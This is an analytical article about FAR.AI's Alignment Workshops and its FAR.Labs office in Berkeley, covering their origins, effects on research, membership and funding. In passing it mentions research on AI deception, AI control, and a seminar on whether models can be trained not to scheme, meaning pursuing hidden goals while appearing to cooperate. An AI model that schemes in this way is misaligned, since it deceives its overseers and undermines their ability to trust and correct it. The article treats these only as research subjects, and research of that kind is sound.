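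- A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer. Until recently such proofs took vastly longer than producing the answer itself, though researchers have been closing the gap.
- An auditor can rerun a sample of requests and compare the answers, but the same model doesn't always give exactly the same output twice.
- Sensors can measure a data center's power use. They give only a rough picture of its activity, which may suit rival countries that want to protect their secrets.

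Other events have been smaller or aimed at a particular profession. FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Bernath's employer, held a workshop in Washington in November 2025 to introduce journalists to AI experts. About 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 to discuss how to detect and prevent deception by AI systems, according to *FAR.AI Staff*. FAR.AI also co-hosts ControlConf with Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

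FAR.AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned an invitation-only workshop for September 28, 2026, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to show faculty, postdocs and PhD students at Harvard, MIT and other universities which problems in AI safety they might work on. *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* describes these aims but was written before the event. The workshop is closer than a policy conference to the original purpose of the Alignment Workshops, which was to recruit machine learning researchers to the field.

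FAR.AI's announced schedule for 2027 leans toward policy. *Events* lists the Brussels conference, the first European edition, for February 4 and the Washington one for April 15 and 16. FAR.AI had not announced a ninth Alignment Workshop by mid-November 2026, so the expansion to three workshops a year may be late.

### Did the workshops change anything?

The clearest product of a FAR.AI event is the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* credits the paper to a meeting on April 19, 2024, when FAR.AI brought a group of scientists to Berkeley to discuss "guaranteed safe" AI.

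The paper proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which would need three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

This idea predates the workshop. FAR.AI itself says the participants had "independently converged" on it beforehand, and Bengio, one of the paper's authors, had already given a keynote about quantitative safety guarantees in New Orleans. The paper appeared three weeks after the meeting, so the writing was probably well under way by then. The paper credits the UK's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and does not name the workshop. Still, Ben Goldhaber of FAR.AI coordinated the paper with Nora Ammann, and getting so many senior researchers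 to agree on one text takes work. FAR.AI probably helped them publish a joint position sooner.

FAR.AI has a weaker claim to credit for Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to automate theoretical alignment research with AI. Jesse Hoogland launched it at the Seoul workshop, and FAR.AI's summary calls this the clearest sign of a new seriousness in the field. But Resolution had already started in June, and it announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving in the same week as the workshop, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). A grant that size must have been arranged before the workshop.

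The founders had also long been working on related problems. *Resolution fka Sequent*, the organization's launch post, says they came from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group. In Singapore more than a year earlier, one of them, Jacob Pfau, had described the UK team's plans to scale up alignment research, possibly using AI agents. The Seoul workshop mainly gave the founders an audience, though earlier workshops may have helped them refine their plans or meet future colleagues.

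Claims about the conference's effect on legislation need similar caution. In a June 2025 press release, now at the top of *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, FAR.AI highlighted Congressman Bill Foster's bill to make AI chip smuggling harder by requiring location checks on the chips. At the following year's conference, Foster reported that the Chip Security Act, which depends on such checks, had passed a House committee almost unanimously. He already had the proposal when he came to the 2025 conference, so the conference can at most have won it some support.

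The verification workshop can lead more directly to new research because its organizers offered quick grants for work on the subject. FAR.AI published its summary before applications closed on June 8, 2026, so the summary could not include the recipients. Any useful work the recipients publish will be easier to trace to a FAR.AI event than most of what results from an Alignment Workshop.

FAR.AI also publishes praise from participants. On *Past Events*, Dragan calls the Alignment Workshop "my go-to event in alignment," and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin calls it the most productive academic event for its length. Bengio praises FAR.AI's conferences more generally. I expect all three mean it, but FAR.AI chose the quotations. None of the three is a typical guest, since Dragan and Knox each served on a program committee and Bengio has given three keynotes.

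Kyungeun Lim had no such connection. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim describes gaining a clearer project and a possible collaborator. A workshop ought to improve research in these ways, but Lim wrote too soon afterward to know whether the collaboration would happen.

No independent evaluation of the workshops appears to be public. Tan wrote that the New Orleans workshop helped bring alignment into the mainstream and mentioned positive feedback, but gave no survey results. ChatGPT, released a year earlier, was drawing far more researchers' attention to AI risk than a meeting of 149 people could.

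The lack of papers that credit an Alignment Workshop is only weak evidence against the workshops' usefulness. Researchers seldom thank a conference for a conversation, and the off-the-record rule discourages them from describing one. FAR.AI's application form already asks people which questions they want to make progress on at the event, so FAR.AI could fairly easily learn more by asking them a year later whether they did.

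## How FAR.Labs works

FAR.Labs is a coworking space in downtown Berkeley where members can work alongside one another all year, whereas an Alignment Workshop lasts a day or two. FAR.AI opened the space in March 2023, eight months after FAR.AI was founded. More than 40 people were using it in 2025, the latest year for which FAR.AI has given a number.

### Why FAR.AI opened an office

In *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organization explained that it opened FAR.Labs to help new groups share knowledge and support one another. A more immediate reason was that it was about to lose its own office.

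FAR.AI's main office had been in the Lightcone Offices, a shared space in Berkeley that opened in August 2021. Lightcone, the group behind the online forum LessWrong, ran the space for people concerned with catastrophic risks. Two other organizations had their main office there: AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, and a startup called Encultured. In late January 2023 Lightcone told all three that it was closing the offices, and the last day was March 24.

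The closure very likely explains why FAR.AI acted in March 2023. FAR.AI did not mention it when describing FAR.Labs later that year, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and AI Impacts moved to FAR.Labs as well. One commenter on the closure had heard that the displaced organizations raised the money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. The closure doesn't fully explain why FAR.AI wanted to host other people, because it could have rented a few rooms for its own staff. Lightcone had offered to put its members in touch with the landlord, WeWork, which rented rooms for $1,000 to $6,000 a month.

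Lightcone closed its offices because its head, Oliver Habryka, had come to doubt that the community they served was doing good, particularly after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of that community. FAR.AI was evidently more optimistic about the community. The offices had not lacked users. By Lightcone's own estimate, 500 to 600 people had used them at some point.

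### From a director to a manager

FAR.AI first planned for FAR.Labs to be more than a coworking space. *Director of FAR Labs*, a job advertisement that closed in May 2023, described the project as an "accelerator" for early-stage research organizations. The director would oversee membership, manage supplies and help with printing, for a salary of $80,000 to $140,000.

Ben Goldhaber, who had worked in operations and engineering at technology companies, held the job from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to his profile, *Ben Goldhaber*. He announced the office and invited applications on October 2, 2023, the date given on the EA Forum's *FAR AI* page. He has since moved to the Future of Life Foundation.

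FAR.AI doesn't seem to have appointed another director. In September 2025 it was advertising instead for a *Co-working Space Manager* to run the office alongside a community manager. The new advertisement dropped the word "accelerator" and emphasized hospitality and maintenance much more. Liz Ibarra now has the job. Jeremy Rich and Jessica Lim have each also been office manager.

It is unclear who took over Goldhaber's authority to choose members. The July 2026 staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, includes a Community Programs Manager, Hale Guyer, who may handle applications. But the chief operating officer, Boston Nyer, could equally make the final decision.

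### Who works there

When Goldhaber opened applications, FAR.Labs had about 30 members, most of them from four "anchor" organizations. He hoped to add one to three more organizations and a handful of independent researchers, and reach 40 to 50 people. By that December the office had about 40 members, including staff of FAR.AI and AI Impacts and people from MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Those three were probably among the four anchors.

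Membership then leveled off. FAR.AI reported 40 to 50 members in its 2024 tax return, republished on the nonprofit-filings site Siviq, and "over 40" in the 2025 manager advertisement. Goldhaber had therefore roughly met his target within a few months, and FAR.AI may not have had the space or the wish to add more members.

These totals probably include FAR.AI's own employees, since FAR.AI counted them as part of the community in its director advertisement. Its staff has more than tripled since December 2023, although some work elsewhere. If more desks have gone to employees, FAR.Labs could be serving fewer outsiders than it did three years ago without any change in the total. FAR.AI could clear this up by publishing separate figures for employees and outsiders.

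FAR.AI has not published a 2026 membership count for FAR.Labs. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a current member organization, listed in an October 2026 version of FAR.AI's programs page, *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*. QURI develops tools for forecasting and estimation, and Goldhaber is on its board.

### Getting a desk

Both individuals and organizations can apply. In 2023, applicants had to be working on AI safety as technical or governance researchers, or in a supporting role such as advocacy or fundraising. FAR.AI gave organizations priority over people working alone.

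Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, after which they need a membership. FAR.AI says in the November 2026 version of *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI* that it prices membership to cover operating costs, but it doesn't give the price there. The free visit suits someone who has come to Berkeley for a single project, and lets prospective members try the office.

Members get an adjustable desk, a 4K monitor and a wired internet connection. They can book anything from a one-person phone booth to an event space for 50. FAR.AI provides lunch and dinner every day, which is expensive but gives people from different organizations a reason to eat together. In 2024 it also ran a team-in-residence program for new organizations.

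### The seminar and other events

People without a desk at FAR.Labs are most likely to come across it through the FAR.AI Seminar, a weekly talk at the office that FAR.AI also streams. In 2023 the speakers came from organizations such as FAR.AI, AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities and Oxford University. Speakers since then have included some of the field's best-known researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan and Anthropic's Sam Bowman, according to *FAR Seminar*.

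The talks in fall 2025 show the range of topics. Jesse Hoogland, then at Timaeus, spoke on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. Three weeks later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked whether developers can simply train models not to scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center discussed how to estimate the probability of very rare events, such as the failures that Gleave later worried about in Seoul. FAR.AI noted in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it had released recordings of all three, and one of Aaron Scher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

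Bengio, Dragan, Bowman, Hobbhahn and Hoogland have also spoken at Alignment Workshops. The seminar therefore lets people in Berkeley, and anyone watching online, regularly hear much the same group of researchers without a workshop invitation.

Other events reach further outside the field. FAR.Labs and Ai Salon, a discussion group founded in San Francisco, tried out a series of evening conversations with dinner beforehand. One session was about how to communicate better with the public about AI safety, and another was about whether philanthropists' money favors some research agendas and neglects present-day harms. FAR.Labs deserves credit for hosting the second discussion, which was an awkward one for an office that depends on philanthropy. Guests still needed the hosts' approval to attend.

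### Who pays

Goldhaber said in October 2023 that FAR.Labs ran at cost or at a slight loss. Members' fees were supposed to cover the office's everyday expenses, while grants paid for visitors, workshops and other programs. He wanted members to eventually support the whole space.

FAR.AI had budgeted a quarter of its 2023 spending for the office. It spent $2.8 million that year, so the office would have cost about $700,000 if it kept to that share. In 2024 the office and its programs cost $1.14 million, which was only 13% of FAR.AI's spending because the rest of the organization had grown so quickly. The 2024 cost came to about $23,000 to $29,000 for each of the 40 to 50 members.

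Members' fees clearly did not cover that. The tax return on Siviq shows that FAR.AI earned $429,091 from all its activities, which is 38% of what FAR.Labs cost. Some of that revenue may have come from consulting, which FAR.AI also charges for, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Goldhaber may still have been right about the everyday costs, because the $1.14 million includes the seminar and the team-in-residence program, which he never expected fees to cover. FAR.AI's own staff also use the office, and FAR.AI earns no revenue from their use of it.

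Grants made up much of the difference. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $280,000 for FAR.Labs, probably in March 2023, and then $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of its grants. Spread evenly over three years, the larger grant comes to about $14,000 per member a year with 40 members, or about $11,000 with 50. These estimates assume that membership stays constant and that none of the money goes to visitors or public events.

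On the same even schedule, the grant would cover about half of what FAR.Labs cost in 2024, so members would be far from paying for the office themselves. Open Philanthropy called it a grant for "office space," so it probably wasn't only for programs. The grant dates from 2024, so FAR.AI will probably need to renew or replace it in 2027.

The subsidy may still be sensible. A researcher between grants can't pay $25,000 a year for a desk. Many members probably live on grants, some from Coefficient Giving, so if fees rose, the same funder would pay part of the increase through its grants to members. However, FAR.AI learns less about how much members value the office than it would if they paid the full price.

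### Other shared offices in the Bay Area

The closest equivalent to FAR.Labs is Constellation, another Berkeley office for people who work on AI safety. Both take short-term visitors, and Constellation also has a visiting fellows program. Someone moving to Berkeley to do safety research could reasonably apply to both.

Lighthaven, Lightcone's later project in Berkeley, is mainly an event campus. Anyone running a suitable program or conference can ask to book it, as MATS has done. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, have permanent workspace there, whereas more than 100 had more or less permanent access to Lightcone's old offices. Habryka now charges for most things. He found that charging made relationships with users "less weird and sycophantic," though it prevents some worthwhile arrangements. Because he has run both kinds of space, his experience is a serious argument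 against subsidizing FAR.Labs indefinitely.

The old Lightcone Offices cost about $1.4 million a year, including rent that Lightcone considered 50% higher than necessary. FAR.Labs costs somewhat less in total but has fewer than half as many members. The comparison is rough because not everyone with access to the Lightcone Offices came in every day, and FAR.AI's figure includes programs.

Mox, a coworking space and startup incubator in San Francisco, is larger than FAR.Labs and has a wider membership, which includes people working on AI safety and on other causes Mox considers important. An early 2025 plan on Manifold Markets' site described a two-floor, 20,000-square-foot building with room for 100 to 200 people. The previous tenant had run it at a profit as a coworking space for AI startups, so a shared office can cover its costs when investors fund its members.

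Mox gives staff of FAR.AI, Lightcone, Redwood Research and several other organizations free access twice a month, which is useful for people from Berkeley who have meetings across the bay.

### Does sharing an office produce research?

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI wrote that the FAR.Labs office "has become a hub for AI safety innovation," but it gave no figures or examples. Nothing it has published traces a particular paper or new organization to a meeting between members.

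The best candidate is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Goldhaber helped coordinate while director of FAR.Labs. But its authors worked at many institutions, so it is better evidence of Goldhaber's skill as an organizer than of the value of a shared workspace.

The most relevant evidence from outside FAR.AI is discouraging. Ben Pace, who helped run the Lightcone Offices, saw few new projects come from collaborations there, except between people with a long history together. He thought most members had not invested much in one another, though he made exceptions for a series of math talks and for some teams working on how AI systems acquire values. Habryka added that several alignment researchers said they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, although he didn't know whether their work had improved.

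Both men were explaining why they wanted to close the offices, so they had reason to dwell on the failures. Before the closure, Pace also interviewed the heads of the three resident organizations and 13 other people, and learned of benefits he had not known about. FAR.Labs is smaller than those offices were and more focused on AI safety, which may make it easier for members to find something to work on together. FAR.AI had been one of the three resident organizations, and it still chose a similar model.

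New collaborations may also be the wrong measure of FAR.Labs, because Goldhaber's first aim was to give people a good place to work. A four-person nonprofit that doesn't have to negotiate a lease, set up the internet or organize lunch has more time for research, even if its staff never collaborate with anyone else in the building. This benefit is plausible, though hard to measure, and a commercial coworking space would provide much of it.

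FAR.AI probably has some useful data, since the 2025 manager was supposed to track office use and satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor measure of research, but the team-in-residence program would be fairly easy to evaluate. FAR.AI could name the teams it hosted and report which still exist, what they have produced, and whether they would have started without the office.
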